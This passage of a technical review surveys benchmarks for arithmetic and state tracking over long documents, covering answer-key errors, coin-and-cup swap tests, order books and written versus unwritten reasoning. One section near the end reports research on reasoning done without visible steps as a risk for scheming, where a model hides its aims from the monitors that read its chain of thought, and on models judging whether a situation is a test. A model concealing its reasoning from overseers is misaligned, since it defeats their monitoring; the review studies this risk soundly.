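The arithmetic is easy, and the harder part is identifying which quarter the question means. Another question about the same documents describes the company and quarter in the same way but asks by what percentage operating revenue *decreased*, and its answer key corresponds to 1.53%. Either the description fits more than one quarter or one of the two questions is faulty. The question file has also contained an answer key of 45444, the number a spreadsheet uses to store 1 June 2024, for a question about a month and year.

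Mistakes in the answer keys were fairly common. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* reports that a later version of the test, AA-LCR v1.1, corrected 16 of the 100 keys. Each question in the original version had at least one tester whose answer matched the key, but this evidently was not enough to catch the errors. People who have just failed a hard question may accept a plausible answer too readily. A better check would have several people work out the answer independently and compare their figures before anyone sees the key.

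In August 2025, scores on the original version ranged from 14.0% for LG's Exaone 4.0 32B to 69.3% for OpenAI's o3. Version 1.1 also has new instructions and a new grading model, so its scores are not directly comparable with those. In November 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1* leaderboard with 88.7%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 88.3% and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 86.3%. These percentages are consistent with 266, 265 and 259 correct answers out of 300, from three runs through the 100 questions, which would put the top two one answer apart. Any of these scores could easily change by six points on another 100 questions of the same kind, so the order of the three means little. Artificial Analysis has since dropped the test from its overall intelligence index.

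AA-LCR also includes questions that need no calculation. One asks which stock exchange a customer of one of the companies trades on, and another asks for the title of the person who usually speaks last in an earnings call. To test calculation, a test-maker would have to select the questions that need it and count the operations each one requires. That would leave well under 100 questions to divide among the levels of difficulty.

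### Patient notes and company filings

An April 2026 test of medical calculations has more questions at each level: 200 that need one arithmetic operation, 200 that need two and 200 that need three. For *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026) took real measurements, such as temperature and blood pressure, from the records of 200 hospital patients. They presented the measurements as structured data, in a fixed sentence pattern, and in wording copied from real patient notes. They generated the questions from templates and calculated the answers with a program.

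A one-step question asks for the pulse pressure, which is the upper blood pressure value minus the lower one. One of the three-step questions asks for the mean arterial pressure, an estimate of the average pressure in the arteries. For a reading of 120/80, the calculation is as follows.

120 − 80 = 40
40 ÷ 3 = 13.3
80 + 13.3 = 93.3

The table gives accuracy on the versions with realistic notes.

| Model | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
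|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode on | 96.0% | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.5% | 92.5% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode off | 95.5% | 84.5% | 68.0% |

Every model was prompted to reason step by step, so even Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off could write down intermediate values. It did about as well as the others on one-step questions, but its score was 27.5 points lower on three-step questions. With thinking mode on, the drop was only three points. The columns differ in more than the number of steps, though. All 200 three-step questions come from two templates, one for mean arterial pressure and one for the percentage change in heart rate. The notes don't explain how to calculate mean arterial pressure, so a model that has never learned the formula will fail those questions however well it handles three steps. The notes average only about 1,500 tokens, so the results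 show how models cope with messy wording rather than with length.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked 100 of the realistic notes by hand and found that 96% matched the underlying records. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 96.7% on the structured data to 92.5% on the notes. Faulty notes could explain a drop of that size, but they are less likely to explain the larger drops of some other models, such as the 24 points lost by UltraMedical, a model trained on medical data.

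Company filings suit the database method because US companies submit their main figures to the regulator in a machine-readable format called XBRL. *LEDGER* (2026) uses these figures to check about 30 key numbers per company and year. The documents are complete annual reports with a median of 124 pages and a length of about 126,000 tokens. *LEDGER* tests finding and extracting figures, but the same material could support calculations with reliable answer keys. A program could take three years of revenue and costs from the XBRL data, calculate how the profit margin changed, and ask a model to do the same from the report.

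*FinMMDocR* (2025) has a model write questions about financial research reports. Its instructions say that each question must require a calculation with several steps and figures from different parts of the report. The answer must be a plain number, without units or percent signs. This makes automatic grading easier, but growth of 8.57% could then be written as 8.57 or 0.0857. AA-LCR's answer keys contain percentages in both forms. The question therefore has to specify which form to use.

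*Fin-RATE* (2026), a test on filings to the US regulator, addresses remembered figures by requiring the grader to mark an answer as incorrect if it contains any number without a clear source in the context. Taken literally, this rule would also reject the result of a calculation, since the text does not state it. Other rules require the grader to verify the inputs and steps of calculations, so the sensible reading is that a derived number is acceptable if its inputs come from the text. A test-maker who adopts the rule should state this explicitly, especially if the grader is a language model.

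### Checking that the document was needed

A model can answer a question about a real document correctly without using the document. The simplest way to check for this is to ask the question without supplying the document. The prompt should ask for a best guess, since a model may otherwise just reply that it has no document. The test-maker should try several models, each several times. A model would not guess 19.4 for the basketball question by luck, so one that gives this answer must know the underlying figures. A correct answer of 2 to a SciTrek question may well be luck, so the test-maker should compare the result with how often a model would be right by guessing small numbers.

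MATHHAY used recent articles partly to avoid this problem, but models released in 2026 may well have seen articles from early 2024 in training. It also compared articles from 2021 to 2024, since older ones might be easier if models had seen them. Accuracy on two-step and three-step questions fell gradually for newer articles, but accuracy on one-step questions stayed about the same, and the paper drew no firm conclusion.

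Another check is to remove one needle and leave the rest of the text in place. If the sentence about the Warriors' 26 three-pointers is gone, a model should reply that the information is missing. If it still answers correctly, it has either memorized the figure or found it elsewhere in the text. Company documents often repeat important figures in the summary, the tables and the notes, so the test-maker has to remove every copy, as well as any other figures from which the missing one can be calculated. In the Digital Realty example, a model can do without the previous quarter's revenue if the text still gives the increase in dollars. Removing each needle in turn also shows whether the question needs all of them, since a question meant to combine three documents may need only two.

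The third check is to change a number. Suppose the article reported 24 successful attempts instead of 26.

24 ÷ 41 × 100 = 58.5
58.5 − 44 = 14.5

A model that answers 14.5 has used the article, while one that answers 19.4 has relied on its memory or on an unchanged copy of the figure. The test-maker also has to change everything that depends on the number. For example, the original article describes 26 as one short of the club's record, which would be false of 24. A careful model might detect the contradiction and reasonably use the original figure.

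Unlike the other two checks, this one leaves a complete problem with a new answer, so the changed version can serve as the test itself. With a database like SciTrek's, a program can delete an entry from a bibliography, update the tables and rerun the query to get the new answer.

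## Running totals and values that change

In the generated problems described so far, every quantity keeps the same value throughout the text. A stock list or bank statement instead gives a starting value and then a series of changes, and the reader has to work out the final value. Researchers call this state tracking, where the state is the current value of everything that can change.

Suppose a text describes three piles of coins and then mentions six changes to them, with other material in between. The table shows the number of coins in each pile after each change.

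| | Change | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| 1 | Add a coin to the left pile | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| 2 | Swap the left and right piles | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | Remove a coin from the middle pile | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | Add a coin to the left pile | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | Swap the left and middle piles | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | Remove a coin from the right pile | 8 | 3 | 5 |

A model that misses change 1 ends up one coin short in the right pile. Missing change 2 causes larger errors, because later changes then apply to the wrong coins. The middle pile ends up with 7 coins instead of 3, and the right pile with 1 instead of 5. The left pile has the correct 8 by luck, so a test of that pile alone would not reveal the mistake.

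The swaps make the order of the changes matter. If change 2 came before change 1, the extra coin would go to a different pile. Without the swaps, a reader could count the additions and removals for each pile in any order.

A solver can find the final count of the middle pile by working backwards from the last change, without tracking all three piles. Change 5 swapped these coins in from the left, change 4 had added one there, and change 2 had swapped the rest in from the right, where the pile started with 2. The answer is 2 + 1 = 3. The problem has an operation count of one, but the solver also has to follow two swaps. For this kind of test, the number of changes is a better guide to difficulty than the operation count.

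### Four kinds of change

Some changes are much easier to follow than others. Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, distinguish four kinds, which they illustrate with variables in a computer program:

- **Set once:** x = 4, and x never changes. The reader only has to find the line.
- **Overwritten:** x = 4, and later x = 2. Only the last line about x counts.
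- **Computed from itself:** x = x + 5. The last line gives only the size of the last step, so the reader needs every change since x last received a fresh value.
- **Swapped:** x and y exchange values. The reader also has to follow the other variables, and has to keep the changes in order.

Their benchmark, StateBench, derives all four versions of a problem from the same source. Suppose x starts at 4, y starts at 9 and the two then swap. In the self-update version, the swap becomes x = x + 5 and y = y − 5. In the overwriting version it becomes x = 9 and y = 4, and in the set-once version the text just repeats the starting values. The versions have the same number of variables and put their changes in the same places, so a difference in scores is more likely to come from the kind of change. (The real problems make each swap through a temporary variable, and the self-updates wrap around at a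 maximum value, like the hours on a clock.)

For each problem, Petty and colleagues also calculated the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could affect the final result. The median was 8% for set-once and overwriting problems, 76% for self-update problems and 75% for swap problems. A mistake on one random line therefore usually doesn't affect the result of an overwriting problem, but it usually does in a self-update or swap problem. Real code contains both situations. In CruxEval, a collection of short Python functions, many functions had a share close to zero and many others were close to 100%.

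StateBench problems have 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables and between 8 and 64,000 changes. Each problem comes in six wordings, including program code, spreadsheet instructions, people moving between rooms, and RULER-style sentences separated by essay text.

### What transformers and recurrent models can do in principle

Most current language models are transformers. At each position in the text, a transformer uses attention to draw on all earlier positions at once and processes the result in a fixed number of layers. A recurrent model processes the text from left to right and updates a fixed-size memory after every token. Hybrid models combine the two.

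Petty and colleagues asked which of the four kinds of problem each design can solve at every length. Their example of a recurrent design is Gated DeltaNet, which has an original and an extended form.

| Kind of change | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Set once | Yes | Yes |
| Overwritten | Not all, unless numerical precision grows with the text | Yes |
| Computed from itself | Yes in an idealised form, if precision grows with the text | Original form: at least some. Extended form: yes |
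| Swapped | No, even then | Original form: unknown. Extended form: yes |

Attention only has to detect whether a certain line occurs anywhere in the text if a value is set once, but if later lines can overwrite the value, it has to pick the latest of many similar lines by telling their positions apart. As the text grows, a model that stores its numbers with a fixed number of digits eventually lacks the precision to distinguish those positions.

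Self-update problems allow a shortcut. The proof for transformers doesn't go through the changes in order but counts how often each one occurs. If x starts at 4 and the text adds 5 seven times and 2 three times, the result is

4 + 7 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 45

however the additions are mixed. Swaps allow no such count, because their order matters. Petty and colleagues rely here on an older result in complexity theory, which depends on a conjecture that most researchers believe but nobody has proved. If it holds, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve every swap problem at every length, even with precision that grows slowly with the text.

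This barrier begins only with five variables. Any series of swaps among four or fewer can mathematically be broken into overwriting and self-update steps, so the StateBench swap problems with two or four variables are, strictly speaking, self-update problems.

Gated DeltaNet can handle swaps because of the way it updates its memory. Leaving out a factor that lets old content fade, the rule is

new memory = (I − βkkᵀ) × old memory + βkvᵀ

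where k is an address in the memory, v is the value to store there, I leaves the memory as it is, and β sets the strength of the change. If β is 1, the rule erases whatever the memory held at k and writes v instead, which is exactly an overwrite. The original form limits β to values from 0 to 1, but the extended form allows values up to 2. With β = 2, k = (1, −1)/√2 and v = 0, the bracket becomes a matrix that exchanges two entries of the memory, so one update performs one swap.

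Petty and colleagues found that the original form can tell whether a count is odd or even if the computer rounds its numbers, although an earlier proof had concluded that it could not. They constructed two memory states such that rounding makes the memory alternate between them at each step, so the current state records whether the number of steps is odd or even.

All these limits apply to a model that answers without writing out intermediate steps. A model that writes down the full state after every change can in principle follow swaps in a text of any length, but in practice it has to write thousands of lines without a mistake.

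### What the models learned

A model may not learn to solve a problem even if its design can solve it in principle. Petty and colleagues trained small models of 275 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on problems with 8 to 256 changes, then tested them on problems with up to 64,000 changes.

The transformers learned set-once and overwriting problems at the lengths they were trained on, but made mistakes on longer ones. The better of two versions remained accurate up to about ten times the training length. Neither version fully learned swap problems, even at the training lengths. The Gated DeltaNet models solved set-once, overwriting and self-update problems perfectly at all lengths. They also learned swap problems at the training lengths, but the extended form remained accurate only up to about ten times those lengths, and the original form began to fail as soon as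 problems were longer than those in training. The extended form can represent a perfect solution for any length, so its failure on longer swap problems came from what it learned in training.

General-purpose open models did worse than these specialists. Two 7-billion-parameter models from the Olmo 3 family, a transformer and a hybrid, did well on set-once problems. They got about 90% of overwriting problems right on short texts and fewer on longer ones. On swap problems they were no better than chance at any length. These scores are each model's best across the six wordings, and wording made a large difference. Small models got nearly all set-once problems right in the RULER style but were close to chance when the same problems described spreadsheet cells. Testing with only one wording could therefore greatly overstate or understate how well a model tracks changes.

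The team also tested four commercial models released in September 2026: Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The models had to write out the final values instead of choosing from five options. All four did well on set-once and overwriting problems. On self-update and swap problems, their accuracy fell as the text grew and reached chance level somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. A StateBench change takes very roughly 15 to 25 tokens, so those lengths correspond to a few hundred to a few thousand changes.

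The failure on self-update problems is more surprising. These problems require only a long sum that restarts whenever the text overwrites the variable, and the theory gives no reason why a model that can write out its steps should fail at that. Petty and colleagues do not state how much reasoning they allowed, how long the answers could be or whether the models could run code. If a model stopped partway through a long calculation, its answer would be marked wrong, just as if it had miscalculated. The results therefore show that the models failed under the conditions of the test, but do not establish why.

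### Coins, cups and an order book

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) describes its settings in more detail. LEAPS is a set of 12 tests by researchers at Princeton University and the trading firm Jane Street. Six of them test state tracking, and three of those resemble the coin example.

The cups test has 100 tables, each with three balls hidden under five cups. The text is a series of swaps, each between two cups on the same table, and the model must say where the three balls on one table ended up. Five is the smallest number of cups for which the theory offers no shortcut. A random guess is right for each ball one time in five.

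The coins test has 100 tables with five piles each. Each change adds a coin to a pile, removes one, or swaps two piles, and the question is about three of the piles. Yen and colleagues first made additions and removals equally likely, but the counts hardly changed, so a model could score well by repeating the starting numbers. They therefore gave each pile its own tendency to grow or shrink. They still use repeating the starting numbers as their naive baseline, which is the score of a simple guess made without keeping track of the changes.

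Coins scores need some care, because the test gives partial credit. Counts can range from 0 to 100, and the score is

1 − average error / 100

so an answer that is wrong by 20 coins still earns 80%. If the true counts were spread evenly over the range, always answering 50 would score about 75%. A score of 60% is therefore poor, although it would be respectable on a test that accepts only exact answers.

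The order-book test simulates a market in which ten traders send orders to buy and sell shares and sometimes cancel them. The model must work out how many shares a new order would trade, and at what average price. Suppose one trader offers 30 shares at 101 and another offers 50 at 102. An order to buy 60 shares at up to 102 would get 30 at each price, for an average of 101.5. If the first trader has already cancelled, the order gets only 50 shares, all at 102. The text lists the orders and cancellations but not the resulting trades, so the model has to infer each trade and reduce the remaining offers accordingly. The naive baseline repeats the quantity and price of the new order.

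Yen and colleagues tested 30 models. Twenty-five were open models from families such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron, tested on texts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The other five were commercial models (GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), which were also tested on texts of 512,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, the commercial models were nearly perfect at finding facts, but on the cups, coins and order book tasks they were often no better than the naive baselines, and sometimes worse.

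The next table shows how scores changed at shorter lengths. Each figure is an average across all six state-tracking tests, in standard deviations from the mean of all models and lengths. The base version of Qwen3.5-35B was not trained to follow instructions or to think before it answers.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.45 | 1.28 |
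| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.97 | 1.32 | 1.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.92 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 1.70 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 1.18 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, base version | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, thinking version | 0.97 | −0.48 | −0.93 |
| Naive baselines | −0.16 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

The five commercial models had almost the same scores at 8,000 tokens, but their scores clearly differed at 128,000. On average they stayed well above the baselines, partly because guessing almost never gives the right answer on the other three tests, which involve program code and commands.

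The thinking version of Qwen3.5-35B beat the base version on inputs of 8,000 tokens but fell behind it from 16,000 tokens on, and at 128,000 it did worse than the naive baselines. Yen and colleagues attribute this largely to its generation budget. Thinking models could write about 16,000 tokens more than the answer needed, and many ran out before they answered. In one cups problem, a Qwen model was copying out the swaps and had numbered 817 of them when its budget ran out.

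That budget may have been large enough. If a swap takes about a dozen tokens, a text of 128,000 tokens contains some 10,000 swaps, but only about 100 of them concern the table in the question. A model that skipped the other 99 tables could write down every relevant swap and have most of its budget left. If so, a model that ran out failed to plan its work, which is a different weakness from losing track of the balls.

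The team also tried budgets of 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. Scores sometimes rose between 8,000 and 16,000 but not beyond. For some open models, the longest texts, at 128,000 tokens, plus the budget exceeded what the model could take in. Qwen3-8B scored zero at that length even on finding facts, so its result there doesn't measure state tracking.

In one variant of the coins test, the team raised the share of swaps from 10% to 90%. At shorter lengths, this cut the four models' scores by up to half, which fits what StateBench suggests about swaps being harder to follow than additions. By 128,000 tokens, the models scored about 60% with either share of swaps, below the naive baseline.

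Three of the settings could make the commercial models look weaker than they are. Each model took only 50 problems per test, so a score near 50% on a test with right-or-wrong answers has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The models ran at medium reasoning effort, although most offer higher settings. They were also instructed not to rely on code, and a short program would solve the coins test exactly.

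Newer versions of three of the five models still have this weakness. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash failed on long self-update and swap problems in StateBench. Progress on other long-context tests is weak evidence that models have improved at these problems. According to Agentpedia, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 scored 79.4 at a million tokens on GraphWalks, a test of searching through a network of links, compared with 68.1 for Opus 4.8. The links in that test stay the same throughout the text, so the gain doesn't show that the newer model is better at following changes.

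### More effort and a longer budget

A similar test with more generous settings can indicate whether more reasoning would have helped. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 operations at high reasoning effort and let them write up to 128,000 tokens. The logs describe 16 slots in a warehouse or a software release, each holding one item. An operation moves the items in two, three or four slots around in a circle, but only if the log marks it as completed in the real system. The question is which item one particular slot holds at the end.

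GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Opus 4.8 answered 18. When they received the final contents of the slots instead of the log, both answered all 40 correctly. In nine of its failures, Opus reached the output limit before giving an answer. GPT-5.6 Sol never wrote more than about 35,000 tokens, so it was well below the limit when it gave its wrong answers. The medium effort and small budget in LEAPS therefore can't fully explain the low scores there.

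Opus's strategy mattered here too. In all 31 answers it completed, Opus described tracing backwards from the slot in the question, as in the example of the middle pile of coins. In six of the nine cases where it ran out of room before finishing, it had started working forwards through all 16 slots instead.

One of Opus's wrong answers came from a single mistake. The model correctly traced an item backwards through 210 moves, but at operation 514 it stayed on slot 8 instead of going to slot 14, where the item had come from. It then followed the wrong item back to the start of the log.

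The trace had covered about 1,500 operations in those 210 moves, so a complete one would take about 280. If a model got each move right with a fixed probability, its chance of completing the trace would be:

0.995²⁸⁰ = 25%
0.998²⁸⁰ = 57%

GPT-5.6 Sol got 23% of its answers right, and Opus got 58% of the answers it completed. A model could score this low while making only one wrong move in every 200 to 500. This estimate is rough because it is based on the length of a single trace, and the GSM-∞ results suggest that a model's error rate is not constant. But it explains how a model can be very reliable at each step and still fail most of the problems.

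Real logs also contain changes that take effect later, such as an order that counts only once someone confirms it. In a second test with 1,024 lines, Guo and colleagues marked some operations as pending until a later line confirmed or cancelled them. Opus answered 12 of 17 questions correctly, compared with 16 of 17 when every change took effect on the line where it appeared. With so few questions, the difference could be due to chance.

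A language model may not keep a running total as it reads. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of models on texts in which objects are put somewhere, moved and removed. They found that the models gathered the relevant changes at the last token, once the question was clear, rather than updating the state with each change. The models handled removals in an especially fragile way, marking an object as removed in general rather than from one particular place.

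Yen and colleagues also found that most scores on the order-book test changed by less than three points when they listed the orders from last to first. This is weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because a model that is mostly guessing would also score about the same in both directions.

### Old values and the results that depend on them

Overwriting problems are easier, and recent thinking models solve them even when a value changes very often. Guo and colleagues replaced an identifier, such as the number of a storage bin, 256 times and asked for the current one. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right in all 36 cases. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was right in only 4, even when it could reason briefly, and gave an old identifier in the other 32. It made no mistakes when the text was equally long but the identifier had only one value.

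A model that answers with an old value may still have the current one available. Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the current value from the internal state of Qwen2.5-7B. Even when the model answered with an old value, the classifier gave the current one an average probability of 85%. They attribute these errors to the old values together drawing more attention than the current one, even if each draws little. If the current value gets ten times as much attention as each old value, with 64 old values it still gets only 10 / (10 + 64), or 14%, of the total.

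A test of access permissions suggests a different cause of the errors. In *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, Guo and Guo (2026) gave models a log of permissions that people grant, withdraw and restore, and asked whether a certain service may act now. Random guessing would score 50%. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 83% after 8 events to 48% after 256. The larger gpt-oss-120b, a thinking model, scored 95% at 256 events and 87% at 1,024. It scored 99% when it received the current state instead of the log.

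Guo and Guo found no measurable difference in two Qwen models' scores between logs with 3 events about the permission in question and logs with 17. Scores did fall when the log was made longer or events about other permissions were added. In the overwriting tests by Guo and colleagues, by contrast, old values lowered scores and unrelated lines had almost no effect. The content of the added text may help explain the difference, since the unrelated lines were filler, while the events about other permissions had the same form as the needed events. Seventeen events may also be too few for old values to interfere with recall of the current one.

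In a problem with several steps, overwriting a value also changes everything calculated from it. Suppose the text of the A-B-C-D problem ends by correcting A from 14 to 12.

B = 3 × 12 = 36
C = 36 − 5 = 31
D = 12 + 31 = 43
2 × 43 − 36 = 50

One changed number alters all three intermediate values and lowers the answer from 60 to 50. The risk of error is greatest if the text has already stated one of the results, for example that D is 51, because the model can then use that outdated value.

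*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes this trap in a test built from long conversations about research, shopping and personal finance. In some conversations, a speaker states a result, one of the numbers behind it later changes, and the model has to work out the result again. The conversations always say which number depends on which. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.5-9B each answered only 14.9% of the questions correctly when given the whole conversation, although the shorter conversations have about 3,000 tokens and the longer ones at most 15,000. Both models ran with written reasoning switched off. The score also covers other traps, such as an outdated value that the speakers mention more often than the current one, so it doesn't show how often the models failed to recalculate.

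A test-maker can measure that directly by adding a correction to a problem generated from a graph and recalculating the answer. Wrong answers then also help identify the mistake. In the example, a model that answers 60 has ignored the correction. One that answers 66 has probably updated B to 36 but kept the old 51 for D, since 2 × 51 − 36 = 66.

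## Deciding what the model may write down or use

A test-maker also has to decide what the model may do between reading a problem and answering it. This choice can change the score more than the problem itself does. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B short texts with two events that each rearrange the same five items. The model gave the correct final order for 3 of 100 texts when it had to answer immediately, and for 96 of 100 when it could write out its steps.

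Most tests use one of four conditions.

| Condition | What the model may do | What the score mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | Write only the answer | How much the model can calculate internally |
| Written steps | Write down intermediate values, such as "B = 42", before answering | Whether it can find the numbers and carry out the steps with its own notes in view |
| Long thinking | Reason for thousands of tokens, check its work and start again | The same, plus how well it plans and how far its generation budget goes |
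| Code or an external record | Run a program, or pass each number or change to one | Whether it reads the text correctly and sets up the right calculation |

Running the same problems under several conditions helps show why a model fails. A model that fails when it must answer immediately but succeeds when it can write out its steps can evidently find the numbers and do the arithmetic. A model that fails even when it can use code has probably misread the text or misunderstood the question.

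A model's settings may not limit its written reasoning as much as the test-maker wants. Lee ran several models at the lowest reasoning setting their providers accepted, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna still wrote a median of 3,431 reasoning tokens per 1,000-event document. A test-maker should therefore record how many tokens each model writes, including any that the provider hides.

### Holding a value without writing it down

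Each layer of a transformer recalculates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and can use the activations at earlier tokens to do so. In the A-B-C-D problem, the transformer can use the 14 in the first sentence to calculate activations that represent 42 at the end of "B is three times A". It can then use the 42 to calculate the activations at the end of "C is B minus 5", although 42 appears nowhere in the text.

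Information can only pass from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones. If the 42 is first computed in layer 20, the sentence about C can use it only from layer 21 on, and the 37 is computed in a later layer still. Each step that depends on the previous one therefore uses up some of the model's fixed number of layers, while independent steps can share layers. Writing "42" avoids this limit because the written number enters at the first layer, so the next step can use all the layers.

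In most tests the question comes after the text, so the model doesn't yet know which values it will need when it reads the needles. Any text after the question, even meaningless filler, gives the model extra tokens at which to calculate. As a reply on Redwood Research's blog explains, the activations at filler tokens can process the problem, and the token that produces the answer can then use the results. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) gave an early demonstration that rows of dots before the answer could work as well as written steps on certain tasks. Filler adds no layers, so it should help more with calculations that can run in parallel than with a long chain of steps.

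### What models can calculate at once

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, measured how much arithmetic recent models can do in this way. A program generated expressions with five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99. The models saw ten solved examples and then had to give the answer immediately. One of the problems comes down to these operations:

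−35 × 23 = −805
−805 ÷ 30 = −27 (rounded down)
−27 × −68 = 1,836
−65 − 1,836 = −1,901
77 − (−56) = 133
133 − (−1,901) = 2,034

Five of the six operations must happen in order, and only the subtraction that gives 133 can happen at the same time as the others. Greenblatt gave the models each problem either once or ten times in a row.

| Model | Problem given once | Problem given ten times |
|---|---|---|
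| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.8% |

Counting from 1 to 100 after the problem helped Opus 4.5 almost as much as the repeats did, raising its score to 58.7%, but the same filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score to 31.8%. On easy competition problems, either repeats or filler raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%.

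These problems have about as many operations as the A-B-C-D problem, but all the numbers are on one line. If they were scattered through a long text, the model would also have to find them, so scores would probably be lower. The results also mean that "answer at once" covers a range of conditions, because repeating the question or adding a page of instructions after it may raise some models' scores without allowing them to write anything.

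Chains of remembered facts are harder. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. Without written steps, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

In early 2026, Greenblatt tested newer models on real facts. One question asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model has to recall 86 without writing it down and then identify radon. With filler that counted to 300, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of questions with two links and 34% of those with three. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%, and no model did clearly better than chance with four links. Models were better at adding several remembered numbers than at following a chain of the same length, which fits the idea that dependent steps use up layers.

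Greenblatt also supplied the facts as lookup tables, which is closer to a test with needles. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, Opus 4.5 made no mistakes on chains of two or three links and correctly followed more than 75% of those with four. Recalling the facts was evidently much of the difficulty in the original questions. But each link in this version only requires matching text, so the result doesn't extend to chains of calculations.

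### Why unwritten reasoning matters for monitoring

Greenblatt is interested in these abilities because of AI safety. Developers can read a model's written steps, or have another model read them, to look for signs of dangerous plans, but they cannot do this with reasoning that stays in the activations. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt (2025) therefore describes such opaque reasoning as a key risk factor for scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers.

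To track the ability over time, Greenblatt estimated how long a strong high-school mathematician would need for problems that a model answers correctly half the time without written steps. This time was 3.5 minutes for Opus 4.5 and had doubled about every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, which Greenblatt acknowledges is a weakness.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a larger 2026 study by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, including Greenblatt, used 43 sets of questions on mathematics, code, knowledge and other subjects. They estimated GPT-5.5's time horizon without a written chain of thought at about three minutes, and the horizon's doubling time at 373 days, with a 95% interval from 167 to 691 days. They think three minutes may be enough to judge whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not enough to plan a long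 deception. The study measured what models could do without visible reasoning, and doesn't claim that current models hide their reasoning.

If a model can often solve a six-operation problem in its activations, a correct answer to a short problem doesn't prove that the model got it from its written steps. A model is less likely to manage without written steps when a problem has many more operations.

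### Asking for every intermediate result

Early long-context tests had the opposite problem, because models could do so little without writing out their steps. Math.Calc, one of 12 tasks in *∞BENCH* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), uses very long expressions of additions and subtractions. In first trials, models struggled to give the final result directly, so the team asked for the running result after every operation and counted the correct values before the first error. For 14 + 42 − 5, a model would have to write 56 and then 51.

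The 50 expressions averaged 43,900 tokens, and so did the correct replies. GPT-4 scored 0.01, compared with 100 for finding a passkey, and the other three models scored 0.00. The common output limit of about 4,000 tokens would have cut off even a perfect reply less than a tenth of the way through. GPT-4's score was so far below a tenth that the model must have gone wrong near the start or hardly attempted the task. When scores are this low, the task can't distinguish a weak model from a slightly better one.

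Some tasks that look like plain retrieval also require the model to write out steps. In *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o short résumés of 100 invented students and asked it to find either the one student with a grade average in a certain range or all ten who had attended a certain university. The last column shows roughly how much GPT-4o wrote.

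| Instruction | One student by grade | Ten students by university | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30% | 0% | 12 |
| Think step by step, but don't check every item | 37% | 10% | 340 |
| Check every item | 100% | 20% | 1,500 |
| Check every item and keep a list of matches | 100% | 90% | 1,700 |

The general instruction to think step by step did little good, but it also told the model not to check the items one by one, which is what the task required. Yu and colleagues estimate the number of steps needed as

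N + (n² + n) / 2

where N is the number of items in the text and n the number of matches. The second part comes from writing out the growing list again after each match, so that its length is 1, then 2, and so on up to n. For 100 students and 10 matches, this gives 100 + 55 = 155 steps.

The number of steps can depend on the length of the text as well as on the question. The A-B-C-D problem takes five operations however long the report is, but counting the depots with more than 40 vans requires checking every depot. A test-maker who lengthens the text of a counting problem also has to raise the generation budget, or the score may fall only because the model ran out of tokens.

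### How a written list guides the search

Counting is simple enough to show what written steps do inside a model. In September 2026, Shan, Hu and colleagues scattered between 1 and 20 records of cities and their scores through texts of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, such as essays by Paul Graham, and asked the model how many records there were (*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*). Most of their 12 comparisons were of a single open model with its thinking mode on and off.

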